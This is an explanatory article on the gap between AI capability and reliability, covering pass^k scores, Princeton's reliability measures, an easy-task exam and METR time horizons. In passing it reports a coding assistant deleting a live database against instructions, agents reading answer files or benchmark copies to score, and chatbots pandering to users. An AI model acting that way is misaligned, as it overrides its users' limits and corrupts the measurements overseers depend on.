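# AI reliability: the gap between what models can do and what they can be trusted to do

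## What it means for a trained AI system to be reliable

An AI system is reliable to the extent that it consistently does what people want across repeated runs of the same task, when they reword the request, and when conditions change. Reliability also depends on how bad the system's failures are. Capability, by contrast, is what a system can do at least some of the time, under favourable conditions. Doing a task once shows that a system is capable of it, but not that someone can give it the same task tomorrow and leave the result unchecked.

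In late 2026 the two are visibly far apart. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have performed at gold-medal level at the ICPC World Finals, an international programming contest for university students, and have contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, set achievements of this kind beside a picture of some coffee mugs. Models from several companies have failed to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. (There are four.)

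### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, not a list of instructions written by programmers like an ordinary program. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of these connections ("weights") when the network makes mistakes on its training data.

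Developers train an AI system in stages. In pretraining, they use an enormous body of text to train a neural network to predict how each passage continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to follow requests. Developers then fine-tune the base model on selected examples, and after that on people's judgments about which outputs they prefer. Next, in reinforcement learning on scored tasks, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, often in mathematics or programming, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score. In practice the stages overlap, and developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

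Developers then connect the model to other software. The result is an agent if that software lets the model use tools to act over many steps, rather than only answer questions. An agent might search the web, edit files or place orders. Unreliability does more harm in an agent, because the agent can act before anyone can intervene.

### Why there is no specification to check against

No one writes out the procedure that a model will follow when, say, a customer wants a refund after the deadline. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, treat this as the main difference between working with language models and established engineering. They distinguish a description of what a task should accomplish from a description of how to verify that an output accomplishes it. The task "solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation.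 In ordinary software, a requirements document supplies the first description and a set of tests supplies the second.

A company might require a supervisor to approve refunds above $500. In a conventional program, an auditor can read the lines of code that carry out this rule and test the program at $500 and $501. With a language model, the company writes the rule into the model's instructions. The rule is just as clear, but the model's weights contain no lines of code that an auditor could read to check it. A correct result at $501 today is evidence, but not proof, that the model will handle a $501 refund correctly tomorrow.

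This is a practical obstacle in fields that depend on such audits. *RBT4DNN* (2025) notes that developers of aircraft and medical devices must trace each test back to the requirement it supports. That becomes difficult when a learned component takes in data such as camera images, for which formal requirements are hard to write. In a research plan on certifying AI, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, similarly concluded that its current reliance on tracing low-level requirements and on repeatable tests is not appropriate or feasible for many AI technologies.

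Another difficulty is that users seldom state a task completely. In an example from Stoica and colleagues, a user asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris. She means the drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but the system gives her the flight time between the European cities. That answer is wrong for her, even though it is consistent with what she wrote.

Developers publish documents called "specifications" or "constitutions" that set out how they want their models to behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes this as an emerging best practice and explains why the boundaries are hard to draw. Some biology laboratory protocols serve harmless and harmful experiments equally well, and a user can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. The documents state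 what developers intend, and developers train models toward them, but they are not compiled into a model the way source code is compiled into a program.

The missing specification also undercuts the usual engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) find that each thing this definition presupposes is ill-defined for agents. "Failure" is ambiguous because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody can list in advance the demands an agent will face. The operating conditions shift as the surrounding software, data and users change. They propose measuring behaviour now and developing the formal theory later, as they say software engineering did when it began by counting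 defects. That order seems right, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for those who need one.

### Two ways of counting success

Measuring behaviour means running the same task several times. Two common scores for these runs are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where it makes good sense: if automatic tests can pick out the one working program among ten candidates, the nine bad ones cost little. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for a different situation, an agent serving airline and shop customers. Each customer gets one conversation, and no automatic test waits at the end of it to discard the bad ones. If an evaluator runs a task n times and sees c successes, the estimates for that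 task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The evaluator then averages over all tasks. Nine successes in ten runs give an estimated pass^4 of 126/210, or 60%. (Raising 0.9 to the fourth power gives 65.6%, but that shortcut overstates the true value on average when 0.9 is itself an estimate from a few runs.)

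Systems with the same average success rate can fail in different ways. Suppose two systems each succeed 90% of the time. The first has a 90% chance of solving any task, independently at each attempt. The second always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the rest.

| | 90% chance on every task | Nine tasks always solved, one never |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 99.99% | 90% |
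| pass^4 | 65.6% | 90% |
| Reliability gap | 34.4 points | 0 points |

The last row is the share of tasks a system solves at least once minus the share it solves every time.

This difference matters to someone deciding what to delegate. If the failures are fixed, the user can identify the task the system gets wrong, do it themselves, and delegate the other nine without checking the results. Rabanser and colleagues similarly point out that when an agent fails on an identifiable subset of tasks, its owners can debug it or put guardrails in the right place. With the other system, any output may be wrong, so either someone checks them all or the user accepts an error in every ten. Checking them all makes delegation worthwhile only if it takes much less effort than doing the work.

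But the erratic system does better when answers are easy to check. With a dependable automatic test and up to four attempts, it gets 99.99% of tasks right, while the steady one stays at 90% however often it tries. This is one reason AI has done so well in mathematics and programming, and why its success there is weak evidence of how it will do on work that is hard to check.

Real systems fall between the two columns. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at their retail tasks, while its pass^8 was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had the same independent 61% chance of success, and 61% if the model always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest. So the model handled some requests dependably but succeeded only some of the time on many others.

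A small reliability gap can mean that a model consistently fails. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, uses pass@3 to measure occasional success and pass^3 to measure consistent success. On 48 tasks in its "go" category, the model GLM-5.3-Flash scored 54.2% on pass@3 and 31.2% on pass^3, a gap of about 23 points. On 18 tasks in the "divert" category, the gap was zero because the model never succeeded. Papers also measure capability differently. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the average success rate, while others use pass@k, and a gap computed from the average usually looks smaller.

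### Changed conditions and control

Repeated runs test a model only under the conditions of those runs. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. Rabanser and colleagues give the mundane examples of a flight database whose dates change from "2025-01-15" to "Jan 15, 2025" after an update, and a customer who writes "end my plan" where another writes "cancel my subscription". A competent clerk would hardly notice either difference, but an agent may fail on both, even if its pass^k was high the week before the update.

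Another property is controllability, which is how far developers and users can determine what a system does, including keeping it within its instructions and stopping it. An agent that books the right flight every time but carries on after its user tells it to stop is reliable at booking but hard to control. Rabanser and colleagues describe an incident in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. In a success rate, that would count as one failed task, the same as misnaming a folder. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can score well on consistency and still pursue something its user did not intend, so good reliability scores do not show that an agent is controllable.

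### Low stakes and high stakes

How much reliability matters depends on how the system is used. In his essay *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the easy case. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. One condition is that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources, since otherwise we could not rely on retraining them later.

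Distribution shift is then tolerable. When conditions change, the system behaves badly for a while, its developers retrain it on the new cases, and the total harm in the meantime is small. Christiano's target is that the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want throughout, should stay within some constant times ρ · d · √T. Here ρ is the most loss a single decision can cause, d is the delay, in decisions, before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. A hundredfold increase in decisions raises this bound only tenfold, so the bound on average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for simple (convex) learning problems, but for neural networks Christiano offers what he acknowledges is a heuristic argument.

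The product ρ · d is the damage that can accumulate before a correction. If a support agent can lose at most $20 in a conversation and retraining takes effect after 1,000 conversations, the exposure is $20,000. If retraining takes effect only after a million conversations, the exposure is $20 million, although no single conversation has become more dangerous. The stakes depend on how a model is used, including the volume of use and the speed of correction, so the same model can have low-stakes and high-stakes uses at the same time.

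A high-stakes use is one in which a single failure, or a few, does serious or irreversible harm. Retraining the system afterwards comes too late to prevent that harm, and good average performance does not make up for it. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, yet unacceptable on its own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Low-stakes use is not automatically safe either. Christiano points out that if people cannot understand what the systems are doing, a situation can deteriorate through many small changes, none of which alarms anyone.

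### Where opinions divide

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is separate from capability, lags behind it, and needs its own measurements, and they propose twelve. Others expect reliability to follow capability after a delay. They can point to a finding by the evaluation group METR, recounted in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), that the length of task at which models succeed half the time doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024. A less hopeful view is that training gives only indirect control over behaviour, because it optimises a stand-in for what developers want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how a chatbot trained to win users' approval learns to pander to their opinions. Engineers may reply that they can build dependable systems around undependable models by using the clear specifications and checkable components that Stoica and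 colleagues recommend.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Do test results carry over to real work, where requests are vaguer and conditions change? Can training make a system dependable, or does it only make failures rarer in the cases it covers? Can anyone show that a system is reliable before its release when there is no specification to check it against? How reliable must a system be for high-stakes uses, given that some of them already rely on fallible people?

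## The view that reliability is a separate quality and lags behind

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University make the fullest case that reliability is a separate quality, in a 2026 paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Drawing on two years of model releases, they argue that accuracy has risen much faster than reliability, and that a weaker system can be dependable within its limits while a more capable one is not. If they are right, developers who want dependable agents will have to measure dependability and train for it, because greater capability will not make a model dependable by default.

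### Four dimensions from older engineering

The group started with the standards of industries that have long had to deal with the consequences of failure, including aviation, nuclear power, railways and car-making. They found the same four concerns in each industry's standards.

They call these consistency (across repeated runs), robustness (to changed conditions and reworded requests), safety (how bad the failures are) and predictability (whether anyone can tell when the system is likely to fail, and in particular whether its stated confidence is a useful guide). They use "safety" narrowly, excluding deliberate attacks on the system and the question of whether it has the right values.

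Any of these can go wrong while the success rate looks fine. In one of their illustrations, an airline's agent approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two, which is a nuisance and a legal risk. In another, a coding agent reports 90% confidence in the bugs it flags but is right only 55% of the time, so a team that automatically blocks flagged changes stalls dozens of good ones.

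They also discuss real cases. In one, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him damages. The chatbot had given no sign of doubt, and the group think that tests of its confidence would have exposed the problem. They make similar claims about several other incidents. But they matched each incident in hindsight to a measure that could have flagged it, and did not run the measures on the systems involved.

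### What the main measures compute

Most of the group's twelve measures are simple. The most telling one for repeated runs is outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = (1/T) · Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. The score drops quickly between these extremes. A task that the agent solves in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one it solves in three out of five scores 0.04. An early version of the paper used a formula that gave 0 to every task that had both successful and failed runs. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, and the published version uses the formula above. With only five runs per task, this formula scores erratic agents slightly too high. A task with a true 50% chance of success will average 0.2 rather than 0, because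 five runs can never split evenly and often split four to one or five to none.

An agent that always fails therefore scores as well as one that always succeeds. The group intended this because they wanted to measure something other than accuracy, but it makes the results harder to interpret than they look.

Prompt robustness is a ratio:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on reworded requests / accuracy on the original requests, 1)

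If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users phrase things differently, the score is 0.75. The group use the same ratio for tool failures and for changes in data formats.

The measures of predictability need a statement of confidence. After each task, the group ask the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how sure it is that its answer was correct. Calibration is the agreement between these ratings and the actual success rate. To compute it, they sort the answers into bands by confidence and compare the two within each band:

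calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) · |success rate in band b − average confidence in band b|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the number of answers overall. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

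An agent can have either quality without the other. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help its owner decide which answers to check. Another agent might report 30% on all its successes and 20% on all its failures. Its ratings are poorly calibrated, but the owner could use them to separate the good answers from the bad ones without error. Discrimination seems more valuable than calibration for deciding what to delegate.

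### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score, which is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the harm when it does.

An agent that keeps to its rules in 99 tasks out of 100 and does the greatest possible harm in the other one would have a safety score of 0.99. No model in the study has an overall reliability score above 0.87, so averaging in safety would make this agent look better. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any decline in safety as a constraint that good scores elsewhere cannot offset. *New Paper*, the group's plain-language account, adds that they also keep safety separate because they are still working out how to measure it.

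### The experiment

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One, GAIA, consists of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. People typically get more than 90% of them right. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the group used the remaining 26.

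Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the group set the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The remaining variation came from differences in how the computation ran, such as rounding that depends on how busy a server is. People often run agents at higher temperatures, so the study may overstate how consistent agents are in ordinary use.

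To test prompt robustness, the group had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. The group also renamed fields and changed date formats in the data that agents received, and injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. The fault test was fairly mild because, in the group's published procedure, the software that injects a fault then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) end in a lasting failure. Most models scored close to 1 on fault robustness, but this is weak evidence that they would cope with tools that are really broken.

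### What changed in two years

The table gives figures, averaged over the two benchmarks, for six of the models in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online companion. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule.

| Model (release) | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Prompt robustness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
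| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
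| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Reliability lags behind accuracy on these figures, though by less than the raw numbers suggest. From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by 63 points and overall reliability by only 0.16. But reliability had little room to rise, because Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.69 on it despite failing five tasks in six. The gain in accuracy closed about three quarters of the gap to a perfect score, and the gain in reliability closed about half.

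The lag is also uneven. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA, and they suggest that τ-bench's structured setting makes consistent behaviour easier. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern well, with a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Google's models fit it less well. The reliability of its Flash models on GAIA rose from 0.74 to 0.84 in a little over a year, while their accuracy rose from 46.7% to 79.2%, according to Princeton's *Provider* page.

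**Consistency.** The group found little progress here, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem, so their runs diverge more. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. *Beyond pass@1*, a separate study of ten open models on 396 tasks, had similar results. Models ranked differently on capability and reliability, and the strongest were the most prone to "meltdowns", in which an agent slips from a coherent plan into disorganised tool calls. This happened in up to 19% of runs, apparently because those models tried more ambitious strategies.

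However, the flat trend in outcome consistency is partly a product of the formula. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both score 0.84, although Haiku solves 12.9% of the tasks and Flash solves 79.2%. An agent that fails nearly every task has to be fairly consistent. At 12.9% accuracy the lowest possible score is (2 × 0.129 − 1)², or 0.55, while at 50% accuracy it is zero. As models improve, they go from failing consistently to succeeding consistently, with a stretch in between where they can be very erratic. That change matters a great deal to users, but models at either end can get the same score. The improvement would show up in pass^k instead.

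Prompt robustness scores should be read with the same caution. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that model a perfect 1.00 on τ-bench, which only means that rewording the requests did not push its accuracy below 20.5%. The measure is more informative for better models, and the group found that several of them lost considerable accuracy on GAIA when the requests were reworded. They suggest that an agent that slightly misreads a question may run a completely different web search, whereas an airline agent on τ-bench has few valid actions to choose from.

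The group report that calibration has clearly improved, especially in Claude models. Some of this improvement comes from accuracy alone. An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would get a calibration score equal to its accuracy, even with no ability to judge its own work. Gemini 3.5 Flash has an accuracy of 80.0% and a calibration score of 0.80, so on this measure it does no better than such an agent. GPT-5.5 does better, with a calibration score of 0.89 and an accuracy of 71.1%.

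Discrimination has improved somewhat on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated, and in some recent models it has declined. In the table, Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination, at 0.54, barely above chance. The group also checked whether agents could raise their success rate by declining the tasks in which they had the least confidence. On τ-bench, most models did no better than if they had declined tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to handle the tasks it is confident about and pass the rest to a person.

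**Safety.** Recent models break fewer rules, though the most common violation is still a wrong charge or refund. On GAIA, almost every model has a compliance score close to 1, even Claude 3 Haiku, so the improvement shows up almost entirely in the 26 airline tasks, where Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of cases. GPT-4o judged whether a rule had been broken, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using an AI judge raises its own reliability concerns. The drop in violations is large enough that a few misjudgments probably wouldn't reverse it. The evidence on rare, severe violations is much weaker, because 26 tasks give them few chances to occur.

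### Two benchmarks and one set-up for each

The group acknowledge that their study covers a narrow range of what agents do. They also used a single scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and returns their results) for each benchmark. A different scaffold might produce quite different scores, and they plan to test widely used ones such as Claude Code.

Their corrections show how much the set-up can matter. In an earlier version, the GAIA scaffold let agents open a file that contained the correct answers, and some agents went to copies of the benchmark on the web. The group blocked both routes. They also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. A fault like that lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency, because the agent fails those tasks every time.

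Errors in the answer keys also distort reliability scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 52.8% on all 50 airline tasks and 71.8% on the 26 with sound answer keys. Its predictability score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. An agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Consistency rose less, from 0.69 to 0.74, so bad answer keys explain much of this model's apparent overconfidence but little of its inconsistency.

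### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A second piece of evidence came from Google in November 2026. Kelly and colleagues, who set the coffee-mug question, built *Humanity's First Exam* to test how reliably models do tasks that most people find easy. It has 544 prompts in 20 categories, including counting objects in pictures, simple arithmetic and following formatting instructions. The exam involves no tools or long conversations, so a failure reflects the model and not the software around it.

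The prompts come in families, each with a seed prompt and three close variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout. A model gets credit for a family only if it succeeds across both the variants and the repeated runs. This combines consistency and robustness to small changes, which the Princeton group measure separately.

The researchers tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When every attempt in a family had to succeed, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the best of them. All five scored 100% on the corresponding measure of occasional success, so they could at least sometimes do the tasks. Across all 18 models, the gap between occasional and consistent success ranged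 from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

These numbers don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The prompt also had to have "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd. The first requirement excludes the easy tasks that all five models solved every time, and there are presumably very many of these. It also tends to widen the reliability gap, because it favours tasks that models solve only on some attempts. The exam's standard is also stricter for models than for people, because a model has to get a task right every time, while a task counts as elementary if a majority of people can do it.

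The exam shows that occasional success is a very poor guide to consistent success. Twelve representative models were almost indistinguishable on occasional success, with reported scores between 98.5% and 100%, but their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when every attempt had to succeed.

The failures are also concentrated in visual perception, which accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helps much less there than on text and symbols. This suggests that many errors occur when the model takes in the picture, and that further reasoning then builds on the mistake. If so, the remedy may be better vision, which is a capability, rather than a general dependability that a developer could add to any model. The exam also cannot show that reliability lags behind, because it tests models at only one point in time.

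### Would enough capability make the separate measures redundant?

Until models are perfect, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that improving accuracy will eventually make models reliable anyway. They accept that a model that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report full confidence in every answer, and they compare this to the point that a classifier that makes no errors cannot be unfair to anyone. But they call the objection practically vacuous, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models approach top scores on the old ones.

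The group's data support the objection more than this reply suggests. Across the 15 models that Princeton lists, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability works out at about 0.92, so accuracy alone predicts the overall score quite well. For example, the three models with accuracies between 79% and 80% have reliability scores of 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86. Part of this correlation is built in, because an overconfident agent's predictability score tends to rise with its accuracy. Still, the group's description of its four dimensions as "independent of raw capability" is true of the concepts but not of the overall score.

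The case for reliability as a separate quality is much stronger for two of the individual measures, outcome consistency and discrimination, than for the average. Accuracy correlates with outcome consistency at only about 0.43 and with discrimination at about 0.53. The group sees the least progress on these two measures, which are also the ones people need to decide which work to hand over unchecked.

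How long measures of consistency stay informative depends on how accurate agents become. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can lie anywhere between 0.36 and 1, so we can still learn a lot by measuring it. At 95% it cannot fall below 0.81, and at 99% it cannot fall below 0.96. On tasks where models reach that level, the objection is right about repeated runs, and a separate measure of consistency adds very little. The model may still not be robust, because its 99% accuracy was measured on the benchmark's wording of each request, and a customer may word the same request differently.

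## The view that reliability follows capability after a delay

A more hopeful view is that today's models are erratic because reliability on any particular task lags behind capability, and that the gap closes as models improve. On this view, if a model finishes a job half the time, its successors a year or two later will finish it nearly every time, and the length of the delay is what matters to a user.

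The evidence for this view comes mostly from METR, which measures the length of task that models can complete. In the notes to its running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects the trend in this length at high success rates to be similar to the trends it has measured at 50% and 80%, but it does not predict that models will become dependable enough for every use.

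### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert rather than the model. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the average time (geometric mean) of the successful attempts as a task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times.

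Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, p follows an S-shaped logistic curve. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

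### Two horizons and one pace

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days, the same pace within the margin of error.

The idea of a delay rests on this result. If the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace, the ratio between them stays fixed, and so does the time the 80% horizon takes to reach the 50% horizon's current length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a factor of about four, or two doublings. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) concluded that tasks AI could then do half the time would be doable 80% of the time 14 months later.

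The pace has since increased. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information, and reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. At that pace, a factor of four to six corresponds to a delay of only seven to nine months.

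Measured 80% horizons are available for older models such as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. It had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest models of September 2026. That figure was converted from scores on other benchmarks, not measured by METR, and Naam argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter.

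In the older figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.3-fold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, while the 80% horizon grew only 1.7-fold, so the ratio between them rose from about 4 to 5.5. A rising ratio would lengthen the delay, which stays constant only if the whole curve moves to longer tasks without changing its slope. But this is weak evidence of a trend, because it compares only two models and the estimates are noisy.

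Estimates of the longest horizons have become noisier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an estimate of about 12 hours for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the two ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart. Before the November update, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon, because a task set that happens to be too easy or too hard shifts all the models together. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged task set in January, the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

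### The half-life model

METR's data stop being informative at some success rate above 80%, because Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence, let alone a 99% one. To estimate the delay before models can do work dependably, we need to explain why they fail more often on longer tasks.

Ord proposed a very simple model in which a long task is a chain of steps and a mistake at any step ruins the whole task. Even a low failure rate per step then makes success unlikely if the task is long enough. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete all 100 with 99% probability, it needs to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

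Ord's model has no need to count steps. It assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that for each minute of human work in the task the agent has the same chance of making a fatal error, given that it has not made one yet. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

This is the same law that describes radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. More generally, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

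To find the horizon for any success rate p, set S(t) equal to p, which gives T_p = −ln(p)/λ. Dividing by the same expression for 50% removes λ:

T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

So the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this ratio predicts 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, and Ord considers the difference within the margin of error. The prediction for GPT-5 is less accurate, at 44 minutes against an estimated 25. The 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and each further nine in the success rate (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) should divide the horizon by about ten.

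The model also strengthens the case for the delay, because it implies that agents can complete longer tasks only by becoming more reliable on short ones. An agent's 50% horizon can double only if its hazard rate halves. At o3's horizon of 110 minutes, the chance of a fatal error is about 0.6% per minute of human work. At a horizon of 40 hours, it would be about 0.03%, and the chance of success on a one-hour task would rise from 69% to 98%.

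Some of the improvement seems to come from recovering after mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. The GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that had not worked in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in 2. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 failures, twice as often as the GPT-4 model. In the half-life model, an agent that catches and repairs nine errors in ten has a hazard rate ten times lower than one that repairs none, so its horizon is ten times longer at every success rate.

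### Converting horizons into waiting times

The delay is the number of doublings between the two horizons multiplied by the time each doubling takes. In Ord's model, the 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon. That is a difference of 6.1 doublings, which take 22 months at 3.6 months each.

METR's own curve gives different answers. Solving it for t yields

T_p = T₅₀ × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.8, so the table uses that value.

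| Success rate | Horizon, half-life model | Delay | Horizon, METR's curve (β = 0.8) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 of T₅₀ | 6 months | 1/5.7 of T₅₀ | 9 months |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 10 months | 1/16 | 14 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 22 months | 1/312 | 30 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 34 months | 1/5,600 | 45 months |

Everything below the first row is an extrapolation, and the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. If a model's 50% horizon is 40 hours, it can do 35-minute tasks with 99% reliability according to the half-life curve, but only tasks of under 8 minutes according to METR's logistic curve. At 99.9% reliability, the limit is about three and a half minutes with the half-life curve and about 26 seconds with METR's. Yet the curves are hard to tell apart in the range where data exist. Ord found that his half-life curve fitted METR's 2025 results about as well as the logistic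 curve, although his has one adjustable number for each AI model and the logistic has two.

The waiting times also assume that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months throughout the wait. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the delay for 99.9% reliability under the half-life model would be five and a half years.

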